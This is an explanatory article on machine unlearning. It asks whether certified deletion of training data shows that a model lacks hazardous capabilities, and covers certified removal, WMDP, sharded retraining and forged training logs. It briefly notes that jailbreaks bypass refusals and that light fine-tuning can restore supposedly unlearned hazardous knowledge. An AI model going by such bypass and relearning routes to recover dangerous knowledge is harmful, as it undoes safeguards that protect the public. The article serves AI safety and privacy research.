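# Certified Data Deletion and the Absence of Hazardous Capability in AI Models

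## Why deleted data and missing capability are different claims

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Some methods offer *certified removal*, a mathematical guarantee that the model left after a deletion is statistically almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data. Researchers developed these guarantees with privacy law in mind, for people who withdraw consent and want a company to delete their records. Developers and policymakers have since taken an interest in unlearning because they want assurance that an AI model cannot give someone real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An ability of that kind is a *hazardous capability*, whatever its source.

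Saying that data were deleted describes a model's history, while saying that a capability is gone describes what the model can do. Models with different histories can have the same ability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes several such mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can deliver.

### What training leaves behind

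A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A training program has the model assign a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across the whole training corpus, so each document contributes many tiny adjustments to parameters that nearly all the other documents have also adjusted. Models do reproduce some training passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorization. But even then, as Cooper and colleagues point out, nobody can cleanly locate one training example among the parameters and remove it.

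Deleting a file from storage does not change the parameters of a model that has already trained on it, so the model answers as it did before. Gray and Smith (2025) make this point in *Technologist Roundtable*, their summary of a meeting between academic researchers and data protection regulators.

The effect is older than language models. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, describe a member of their laboratory whose friend borrowed his laptop and searched Google for the TV show "Jeopardy!". The laptop's owner later deleted the search from his history but kept getting news about the show on his phone. Deleting the search had not removed the inference that Google's software had drawn from it.

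### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" soon after the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten". By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Removing a link is much easier than undoing what a system has learned from the linked page. One way to undo it is to delete the data and retrain, but this took more than a day for Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on its training examples only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, they subtracted its terms from the sums and recomputed the model, which took less than a second. The large neural networks behind today's language models can't be reduced to a small number of sums, so this method doesn't work for them.

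The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gave individuals a statutory right to erasure. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as stored data, though Cooper and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) was prompted by an email from UK Biobank telling one of the researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, and scientists had by then trained thousands of classifiers on those records.

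Under a definition that Ginart and colleagues proposed and later work builds on, a deletion succeeds if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the deleted record. The full training set *D* is divided into the *forget set* *F*, which holds the examples whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* *R*, which holds all the others. The *retrained reference* is the model trained from scratch on *R* alone. Because training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), the reference is strictly a distribution over models. Certified removal requires only that the two distributions be provably close.

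Retraining without the deleted record satisfies the definition, so Ginart and colleagues saw the difficulty as computational. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep learning model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Ginart and colleagues also noticed that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset supports perfect deletion under their definition, since one can run it again without the deleted record. The definition limits what the deleted record contributed, but not what the rest of the data reveal.

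Certified deletion may be enough to resolve a privacy complaint, because the wrong can lie in having used the data at all. European regulators have been moving toward remedies that affect the model itself. Ireland's supervisory authority asked the European Data Protection Board when an AI model counts as anonymous, which is the first question listed in the Board's opinion (EDPB, 2024). If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities might order it to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

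Researchers later applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that unlearning is a sturdier defense, because a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak succeeds. They also built a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which in the paper's published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, and exclude sensitive material so that researchers can share the test safely. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but they do not treat a high score as proof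 that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

This new use of "unlearning" does not follow the term's original definition. Li and colleagues tested their method by whether WMDP scores fell while general abilities survived, and did not compare the result with a retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this use of the term in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, judged against retraining, and they classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression.

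Research on unlearning has grown quickly. Cooper and colleagues counted 810 papers by December 4, 2024, 428 of them from that year. But researchers at a July 2025 meeting, summarized by Gray and Smith, agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning and that most relied on filters. For hazardous knowledge, *ConceptGuard* (2026) still describes unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution".

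### Documents, knowledge and capability

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000,000 documents, some of which relate to a fictional compound. The developer does not want the model to help anyone make the compound.

| Documents | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | Describe the compound and give its recipe |
| Unflagged paraphrases | 60 | Give the same recipe in other words |
| Ordinary chemistry texts | 900 | Never mention the recipe, but a reader could work it out from them |
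| Everything else | 999,000 | Irrelevant to the compound |

Now someone asks the developer to get the compound out of the model. What should go?

The request could be to remove the influence of particular documents, say the 40 flagged ones. That is precise because the forget set has 40 members, the retain set has 999,960, and the retrained reference defines success.

The target of deletion could be a piece of knowledge, such as a recipe that a hundred documents state and 900 more imply. Cooper and colleagues distinguish *observed information*, which the training data present explicitly, from *latent information*, which one can derive from patterns in the data. If one text states that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos's being in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information. A developer can delete a sentence from a corpus,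 but to remove a conclusion that no document states, the developer has to decide which of its premises to delete.

The target of removal could instead be the capability to help a person make the compound, which might mean adapting the recipe to the equipment at hand or working out why a batch failed. That takes the recipe, general chemistry and some reasoning skill. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge interacting, often across domains. Tracing a capability to particular training examples is therefore much harder than tracing a fact. Nor can any dataset settle whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a policy choice, and a different choice might be reasonable for another application.

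Deleting documents can destroy a capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model generated. The training improves the model's mathematics well beyond the problems in the set. If a court orders the solutions deleted, and the reference model retrained without them is worse at mathematics, a correctly unlearned model has to be worse too. Refusing to answer the original problems would not count as deletion. A successful deletion leaves a model with whatever abilities the reference has, including any unwanted ones.

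### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues divide the methods into *removal*, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and *suppression*, which makes unwanted content less likely to appear in outputs. The cleanest form of removal is retraining without the chosen data. A developer can suppress content by training the model further or by putting a filter around the unchanged model, but neither guarantees that the original data no longer influence the parameters.

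Deleting data and blocking answers are not substitutes for each other. Suppose the developer in the example installs a filter that blocks every answer containing the recipe. The 40 flagged documents still influence the parameters, so the developer has not fulfilled an order to delete them. If the developer instead retrains on the other 999,960 documents, that fully satisfies the order, but the model may still recite the recipe, having learned it from the 60 paraphrases.

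Something similar has happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but Cooper and colleagues show that it still responds to the prompt "Mickey Mouse" with a picture resembling the character. This is probably because people had licensed their own snapshots with Mickey in them, from places such as Disney World. This single demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often. Because the information stayed in the data in another form, as with the paraphrases, it is not evidence that a model can reconstruct what it never saw.

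Cooper and colleagues argue that reconstruction is possible but don't test it experimentally. They point out that the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from a high school chemistry curriculum, and that removing all high school chemistry from a model would be far too broad. They seem right about what the curriculum implies, but whether a given model would carry out the derivation is a separate, empirical question.

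### Four premises

Can proof of deletion still support the claim that a capability is absent? It can if four premises hold.

1. *Match:* the released model behaves like the retrained reference.
2. *Coverage:* the forget set holds every document that teaches the capability.
3. *Source:* a model trained without those documents lacks the capability.
4. *Durability:* nobody can cheaply supply later what the model lacks at release.

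Coverage and source together imply that the retrained reference lacks the capability. If match also holds, the released model lacks it on the day of release, and if durability holds too, the model still lacks it in later use. A removal certificate is evidence for match, but the other three conditions need separate evidence.

Suppose match holds perfectly and the forget set contains the 40 flagged documents. Coverage still fails, because 60 of the 100 documents that state the recipe remain in the retain set. No unlearning algorithm fixes this, because *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that every such method needs someone to identify the target knowledge first and represent it as forget data.

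With a better search, the developer finds the paraphrases and deletes all 100 documents. Coverage now holds if "teaches" means "states the recipe". The argument then depends on source, meaning whether a model trained on the remaining 999,900 documents can work out the recipe from the 900 chemistry texts. The developer could define "teaches" more widely and delete those texts as well. Source would then be easier to believe, but the model would lose 900 texts of ordinary chemistry that are useful to students and pharmacists. Coverage and source trade off against each other whenever a hazard follows from useful knowledge.

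Durability concerns what happens after deletion. A user might paste one of the 40 documents into a prompt, or train the released model on all of them. Barez and colleagues cite several experiments in which a little further training, in some cases on harmless, unrelated text, restored hazardous knowledge that had supposedly been unlearned. These results are strong evidence against the methods tested, which Barez and colleagues say typically mask a capability and leave most of the underlying mechanism in place. The results are weaker evidence against certified removal, because a model that matches a reference with no trace of the recipe has no masked knowledge for unrelated text to restore. Someone would have to supply the missing information.

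A failed premise does not show that the capability is present. A small model could train on all 100 recipe documents and still be useless to anyone in a laboratory. But the certificate no longer supports the claim that the capability is absent, so the developer needs another reason to believe it.

The argument from deletion to absence is strong in some cases. If a private phone number appears in three documents, a search for the digits finds them, and nothing in the rest of the corpus implies the number, so a retrained model could produce it only by a lucky guess. Coverage and source pose almost no difficulty here, which helps explain why Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable application of unlearning. Some hazards may be similar. Cooper and colleagues accept that a developer may be able to remove some data with a high potential for harmful use from a training set, such as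 the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. The argument is most plausible for long, arbitrary details like these and least plausible for anything a competent chemist could work out from textbooks.

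## What indistinguishability from retraining promises

A certificate can prove only the premise that a deletion procedure closely matches retraining without the deleted data. A developer who has to delete a record can retrain the model without it or apply a faster procedure to the trained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calls the faster procedure certified if it produces any given kind of model with almost the same probability as retraining does.

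### The definition

Let *A* be the training algorithm, so that *A*(*D*) is the model it produces from the dataset *D*. Let *x* be the record to delete, and let *M* be the removal procedure, which takes the trained model, the dataset and *x*, and returns an updated model. Finally, let *T* be any set of models. Then *M* performs ε-certified removal for *A* if, for every *T*, every *D* and every *x* in *D*,

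$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction divides the probability that the updated model belongs to *T* by the probability that the retrained reference does. If epsilon (ε) is 0, the two probabilities must be equal. If epsilon is 0.5, the first can be anything from 0.61 to 1.65 times the second. Retraining from scratch achieves an epsilon of 0.

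This bound is strict about rare events. If retraining can never produce a model in *T*, the removal procedure must never produce one either. Guo and colleagues therefore also define (ε, δ)-certified removal, which adds a small allowance, delta (δ), in both directions:

$$P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D \setminus x) \in T) + \delta$$

$$P(A(D \setminus x) \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T) + \delta$$

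Delta is roughly the probability that the stricter bound fails, and the failure can be total. A procedure that returns the original model with probability delta, and otherwise retrains properly, satisfies the relaxed definition even with an epsilon of 0. A certificate with a delta of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a 1% chance that the developer deleted nothing.

The definition must hold for every *T*, so no one can choose a convenient test. *T* could be the models whose first parameter is positive, the models that complete a given sentence in a certain way, or the models that would pass an exam that has not been written yet. It can also be a test built around the deleted record. The definition must also hold for every *D* and every *x*, which makes it a worst-case guarantee. A method that works for typical records but fails for one outlier does not qualify. Guo and colleagues state the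 definition for a single record. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version from earlier work in which a forget set *F* replaces *x*.

The definition fixes *x* before training, so it assumes that the choice of record does not depend on how the model turned out. Mercuri and colleagues point out that in practice people may be more likely to request deletion once they know what a model has decided about them, and that some methods need modification to handle such requests.

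The probabilities in the definition come from the randomness in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Training a thousand times with different random seeds would produce a thousand somewhat different models. A certificate compares the collection of models that removal could produce with the collection that retraining could produce, and is not a property of any single set of weights. Removal and retraining can produce the same weights, and inspecting those weights cannot then reveal which method the developer used. The developer also releases only one model from the collection. If one retraining run in a thousand produces a model with some dangerous skill, the released model could have that skill too, and the certificate would still be valid.

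### What an attacker can learn

Guo and colleagues were concerned with privacy, particularly *membership inference*, where an attacker tries to work out from a model whether its training data included a certain record. Suppose the attacker knows that a model is equally likely to be an updated one, which was once trained on *x*, or a retrained one, which never was. Examining the model can shift those even odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With an epsilon of 0.5, the odds go from 1:1 to at most 1.65:1, so even the best attacker guesses right at most 62% of the time.

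The attacker in this argument sees only the model left after the deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, consider an attacker who also saw the model before it. If a service publishes the exact sum of its users' numbers before and after Alice deletes hers, anyone can subtract the second sum from the first to learn her number. The deletion was still perfect, because the new sum is exactly what the service would have computed without Alice.

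Deletion can even expose people who did not request it. Suppose the service publishes the median of an odd number of values, and Alice's value lies above it. When Alice withdraws, the published figure moves down to the next value, which belongs to somebody else. Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that an algorithm can solve privately as long as nobody deletes anything. Once deletions are allowed, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the successive answers. Both leaks can occur even if the service retrains from scratch after each request, so any definition that retraining satisfies must permit them.

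Membership inference also does not establish whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues note that an attacker may be unable to show that a model trained on any document in the forget set, even though the model learned the same information from other documents.

### How the reference's abilities carry over

The definition holds for every set of models, so let *T* be the set of models that pass some capability test, such as answering 150 out of 200 questions about how to make a compound. Write *p* for the probability that the retrained reference passes, and *q* for the probability that the released model does. If delta is close to 0, the definition becomes

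$$e^{-\varepsilon} p \le q \le e^{\varepsilon} p$$

If epsilon is 0.5 and the reference passes with probability 0.9, the released model must pass with probability at least 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. Applying the definition to the models that fail the test gives a tighter bound. The reference fails with probability 0.1, so the released model fails with probability at most 0.165 and so passes with probability at least 0.835. If the reference passes with probability 0.001, the released model passes with probability at most 0.00165.

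The table gives the tightest limits that follow from both versions of the argument, along with the best possible hit rate for the attacker from the previous section.

| Epsilon | Attacker guesses right at most | Released model passes, if the reference passes with probability 0.9 | Released model passes, if the reference passes with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.889 to 0.910 | 0.0009 to 0.0011 |
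| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.835 to 0.939 | 0.0006 to 0.0016 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.728 to 0.963 | 0.0004 to 0.0027 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 to 0.995 | 0.00005 to 0.020 |

So the certificate ties the released model's behavior to the reference's, whether or not the reference has the hazardous capability. In the earlier example, a developer deletes 40 flagged documents about a fictional compound while 60 paraphrases stay in the training data. If nine out of ten retraining runs on the remaining documents produce a model that recites the recipe, a certificate with an epsilon of 0.5 proves that the released model will probably recite it too. A stricter certificate would only tie the released model more closely to a reference that can recite the recipe. If the developer had also deleted the paraphrases, and only one retraining run in a thousand could still produce the recipe, the same certificate would prove that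 the released model is very unlikely to produce it.

Besides direct questions, the transfer covers tests that include anything else a person might do to a model, such as trying a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, or training the model further on unrelated text and then asking for the recipe. Whether a model passes depends on its weights and perhaps on some fresh randomness, so the bound still applies. A released model under a tight certificate is therefore about as hard to make dangerous as the reference is. Yoon and colleagues suggest a similar check. If harmless further training brings the deleted knowledge back in the unlearned model but not in a retrained one, the unlearned model still had it in some latent form.

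Delta matters most when the hazard is rare. If the reference passes with probability 0.001, a delta of 0.01 raises the upper limit from 0.00165 to about 0.012, nearly all of which comes from delta. To certify that a severe capability is very unlikely, a developer needs a delta well below the probability they are willing to tolerate.

The inequality relates *q* to *p* but doesn't give a value for *p*. Somebody has to find out by other means what a model trained on the retain set can do, which depends on coverage and source.

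### Close weights and differential privacy

Removal can fail even when the updated weights are very close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a linear model has one weight per input feature and is trained on *d* examples. In the *k*th example, only the *k*th feature is switched on and the correct answer is *k*. If training starts from zero, a feature gets a non-zero weight only if the example that uses it was in the training data. Suppose an approximate method deletes the seventh example by shrinking the seventh weight to 0.0001. The retrained model has a weight of exactly 0 there, so the two models are extremely close, but anyone who sees the 0.0001 knows that the seventh example was in the training data.

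Let *T* be the models whose seventh weight isn't zero. The updated model is in *T* with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so no value of epsilon satisfies the definition. Guo and colleagues solve this by adding enough randomness during training to hide the small error their removal step leaves.

The inequality in certified removal comes from *differential privacy*, a guarantee that an algorithm's output hardly depends on any one record. Differential privacy compares *A*(*D*) with *A*(*D′*), where the two datasets differ in a single record, and requires the same bound on the ratio for every set of models. If a training algorithm satisfies this, a model trained with *x* is already almost indistinguishable from one trained without it. Differential privacy is therefore sufficient for certified removal, because the removal procedure can return the model unchanged.

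Removal doesn't require differential privacy, though. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores all its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar one. The classifier is far from private, since it contains the data. But deleting an example from the stored list gives exactly the classifier that training without that example would have produced, so removal is perfect and takes almost no time. Guo and colleagues see differential privacy and full retraining as two ends of a range. With differential privacy, deletion takes no extra computation but the model is usually a good deal less accurate, while retraining preserves accuracy but takes a great deal of computation.

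Differentially private models show how little a deletion certificate implies about a model's knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that deleting one example from such a model requires no change to it, even if it has learned the underlying concept perfectly. Removing the concept would require substantial changes. A developer could therefore honor a request to delete one flagged document, provide a valid proof, and release a model with exactly the same abilities as before.

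### Whether behavior escapes the guarantee

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that researchers should aim for statistical guarantees about a model's outputs instead of indistinguishability from retraining. The first of their three objections to the current goal is that similar parameters do not imply similar behavior.

A small change to a model's weights can cause a large change in its output. Suppose a model computes *a* × *b* × *x*. If *a* is 1,000,000, changing *b* by 0.001 changes the output for *x* = 1 by 1,000. In an experiment on five pretrained image classifiers, the signs of some first-layer weights were flipped, while the overall change in the weights was kept within 2%. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 19.5 percentage points. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-T fell by 81.9 points, and its predictions changed on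 99% of the images.

This is good evidence against judging removal by the distance between two sets of weights, and Guo and colleagues' regression example supports the same conclusion. But certified removal bounds the probability of every set of models, not a distance. One such set is all the models that behave in a particular way, so the guarantee also covers behavior. Alkhatib and colleagues state the definition correctly, in terms of probabilities, but then mostly argue against distance. They also write that even certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about outputs, which is wrong as stated because it gives a guarantee *relative to the reference*.

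One piece of their evidence does involve a certified method. They compare heat maps showing which parts of a forgotten image most affect a classifier's answer, and the certified model's map looks different from a retrained model's. This compares only one model of each kind, and two retraining runs with different seeds might also give different maps. Finding a violation of the certificate would require many runs of both procedures. A real difference would also be unsurprising if epsilon were large, since an epsilon of 3 lets the pass rate fall from 0.9 to 0.045 in the table above.

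Mercuri and colleagues restate Guo and colleagues' definition in terms of outputs. For each input, they bound the probability of each set of possible outputs. This version is weaker because it treats one input at a time, though it looks closer to what a user cares about. Suppose the reference training procedure produces a model that answers all 200 questions on a test correctly in half of its runs and none of them in the other half, while another procedure produces models that get a random half of the questions right. Both have the same chance of success on any single question, but models from the first pass a test with a threshold of 150 half the time, and models from the second almost never do. The original definition rules out such a difference because it applies to sets of models.

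The objection is partly right. Because the guarantee is relative, practitioners who want to know how an unlearned model will behave often retrain a reference model and examine it, but unlearning was supposed to avoid that retraining. Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible. They recommend that practitioners disclose which substitute they used, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. Such a substitute gives only an estimate of *p*, not a proof.

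### Forged training records

Alkhatib and colleagues next object that a developer can fake the evidence. This objection rests on Thudi, Jia and colleagues' *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Suppose a developer claims to have retrained a model without a particular data record and offers a log as proof. The log lists the model's parameters at each step and the small batch of examples used to reach the next. An auditor can recompute the steps and check that they match.

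Each training step depends only on the average adjustment computed from the examples in its batch, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. The developer can therefore replace every batch in the original log that contains the record with a near match that doesn't. The log then appears to describe training without the record, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, sampling many random batches and keeping the best match. With batches of 1,000 examples, the discrepancy at each step was around one part in a million.

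Later work suggests that auditors can catch these forgeries. Honest recomputation also produces small discrepancies, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the noise in the two more precise number formats they tried, and about 100 times in the least precise. Replacing one example in a large batch was much harder to detect, and the error sometimes fell within the noise. It is also difficult to set the threshold for flagging a log, because an honest log made on one type of processor can look suspicious when recomputed on another.

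*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves for several classes of model that data points able to imitate a given update are extremely rare, so a forger would need unusual data that an auditor could in principle spot. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs that show a computation took place without revealing the data, and it includes specific defenses against two published forging methods.

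Forgery seems better treated as a problem of evidence. Alkhatib and colleagues instead treat it as a defect in the idea of indistinguishability. Thudi and colleagues do show that someone who picks batches cleverly enough could make even the distributions of models trained with and without a record coincide. But Guo and colleagues' definition fixes the training algorithm *A*, and an algorithm with hand-picked batches is a different algorithm. Thudi and colleagues' work implies that weights alone can never prove a deletion, so a certified method also needs a check that the developer actually ran it. Without that check, the match with retraining may fail without anyone knowing. An audit of outputs avoids this problem only because it does not cover the model's history.

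### When the retrained model itself misbehaves

Finally, Alkhatib and colleagues object that the retrained model may do what the deletion was meant to prevent. They prompted a version of CommonCanvas for SpongeBob SquarePants, much as Cooper and colleagues did with Mickey Mouse, and it generated recognizable images of the character. They also cite a language model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia articles.

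They also tested a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Retraining it without the forget set lowered its accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, which is still far above chance for a collection with so many categories. They then had each model give a set of plausible labels for each image, calibrated to miss the true label about 5% of the time. On the forgotten images, the miss rate rose only from 6% for the original model to 8% for the retrained one. This second result is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it looks, because a model can keep the right label in its set by making the set longer.

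Better engineering does not answer this objection. Exact removal and a perfectly trustworthy audit would answer the other two, but the transfer inequality shows that exact removal reproduces the reference model's behavior, good or bad. Triantafillou and colleagues give an example using a dataset of shapes, where the forget set contains two circles and a star. The model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few stars are left. Deletion removes only the additional knowledge that those particular examples provided, and the two circles provided hardly any.

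Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this objection but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that a retrained model may still answer questions about deleted material when the same information appears in data the developer was allowed to keep, and that it may give made-up answers where the deleted data would have supplied the facts. They do not consider either a failure, because unlearning is a claim about the influence of a particular dataset and does not guarantee that the model will withhold answers or be accurate. They would therefore reserve the term for deletion judged against retraining, and call the other goals suppression, editing or alignment. As a compromise, they would accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each had its own guarantee and standard of comparison.

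The two sides agree about what a certificate implies but disagree about whether it is still worth seeking. No output guarantee can resolve a complaint about the use of the data itself, and Alkhatib and colleagues concede that data protection law mostly concerns how companies process data. A certificate is of little use to someone worried about weapons unless the reference model is harmless. Yoon and colleagues' proposal looks like the better fix because it keeps a precise guarantee for the people who need it and removes the misleading suggestion that the guarantee covers everything else.

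Triantafillou and colleagues use the terms the other way around. They call Guo and colleagues' goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior. Their standard for unlearning is a model retrained without *every* example of the behavior, including those the developer never found. For the fictional compound, that means removing all 100 documents that state the recipe, even if the developer can supply only 40 of them.

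This makes coverage part of the definition of success, which is closer to what a safety team wants, but it does not address the source premise. Triantafillou and colleagues *assume*, in their circles-and-stars illustration of unlearning, that a model trained without any example of a behavior will lack the behavior. They also limit their definition to behaviors that come from an identifiable part of the training data. A general ability such as detecting edges in images may come from many different examples, with no natural subset to delete, and they leave the removal of such abilities to other definitions.

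## Which models can be given a deletion certificate

Researchers can certify deletion from linear models and from small neural networks. For large language models, the only established way to match a model retrained without the deleted documents is to do that retraining. A method that avoids it needs a proof that bounds how far the released model is from the one retraining would have produced. Such a proof is manageable when only one model fits the data best, and hard when training could produce many different models.

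### Correcting a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training looks for the weights *w* with the lowest loss, a measure of total error on the training data. Guo and colleagues use losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) and add a regularization term, which penalizes large weights:

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

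This loss has exactly one lowest point, *w\**. The gradient, or slope, is zero there because the contributions of the *n* examples cancel out. Deleting an example takes away its contribution, Δ, so the remaining loss has a gradient of −Δ at *w\**, and its lowest point is somewhere else. The removal mechanism estimates the new lowest point from this gradient and from *H*, the curvature of the remaining loss, and moves the weights there in one step:

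$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

This is a Newton update. Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that value for every case, and its training examples are 2, 4 and 9. With squared error and no regularization, the best weight is the mean, 5. To delete the 9, the developer computes Δ = 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. Each remaining example contributes a curvature of 2, so *H* = 4, and the new weight is 5 − 8/4 = 3. Retraining on 2 and 4 would give the same weight, since their mean is 3.

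The step is exact because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. Least-squares regression therefore gets an epsilon of 0 with no added noise. In logistic regression, a standard method for classification, the curvature changes as the weights move, so a step based on the curvature at *w\** slightly misses the new lowest point. The gradient there is small but not zero. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most

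$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

where *C* limits the gradient from any one example and γ limits how fast the curvature changes. More data and stronger regularization both shrink the leftover gradient.

Even a small leftover gradient reveals the deletion. An attacker who has the remaining data can compute the gradient at the released weights, and any nonzero value means that the developer did not retrain. The gradient's direction also depends on Δ, so it carries information about the deleted example.

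Guo and colleagues hide the leftover gradient, *u*, by adding a random term, $b^\top w$, to the loss before training. An attacker who computes the gradient of the original loss then gets −*b* from a retrained model and *u* − *b* from a corrected one. When *b* is usually much longer than *u*, both look like random vectors, and epsilon measures how well anyone could tell them apart. With Gaussian noise and a delta of 0.0001, an epsilon of 1 requires a standard deviation about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover gradient.

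Each deletion leaves some residue in the model, and the residue adds up. Once the bound on the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain. More noise allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. Some examples use up more of the limit on deletions than others. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove.

The proof behind the Newton certificate assumes that training reached the exact minimum of the loss, which real training often doesn't. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, tested the certificate on a linear model that estimates depth in photographs. After 1,000 training steps, its epsilon was about 4,000, too large to give any meaningful guarantee. It became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more. Their method tracks how much each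 example influences training and adds only the noise needed for a particular deletion, typically about a tenth of what a uniform guarantee would require. But each certificate covers only one deletion request, not a sequence, and the proofs apply only to convex losses.

Size is also an obstacle, because the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights would need 10<sup>18</sup> entries. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids the matrix and does not require convexity. During training, the developer builds up a vector for each example that estimates how the final weights would have differed without that example. To delete an example, the developer adds its vector to the weights, then adds noise to mask the remaining error. This takes milliseconds, but a developer with a million documents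 and a billion weights would have to store 10<sup>15</sup> numbers.

### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set up training so that later retraining takes less computation. They divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each. The developer adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. The finished models vote on every prediction.

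To delete an example, the developer reloads the weights saved before training on the slice that contains it and retrains only that model from there, since the other models were not trained on the example. The result has exactly the same distribution as running the whole sharded procedure without the example, so epsilon is 0 for any loss function. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight deletions from a dataset of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

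The retrained reference here is an ensemble of models, each trained on a twentieth of the data. Mercuri and colleagues call these models weak learners. On difficult tasks, the ensemble can be much less accurate than a single model trained on all the data, and the certificate links the released model's abilities to the ensemble's.

The speed of retraining depends on how the deleted examples are distributed across shards. If 40 flagged documents are spread at random over 20 shards, about 17 shards will contain at least one, and the developer has to retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues save time by grouping the data people are most likely to ask to have deleted. A developer who expected to have to delete chemistry texts could put them all in one shard.

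Voting suits a classifier, which picks from a fixed set of labels, but not a model that writes text. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes a workaround that generates synthetic database records by sampling from each model and pooling the samples. Pooling would be less useful for answering a question, because it would produce twenty separate answers. A developer could instead average the models' probabilities for the next word, but each model would still have learned from only a twentieth of the text.

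### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many low points, and nobody can calculate which one retraining without the deleted data would have reached. Researchers can still add enough noise to hide the difference between the model after deletion and a retrained one.

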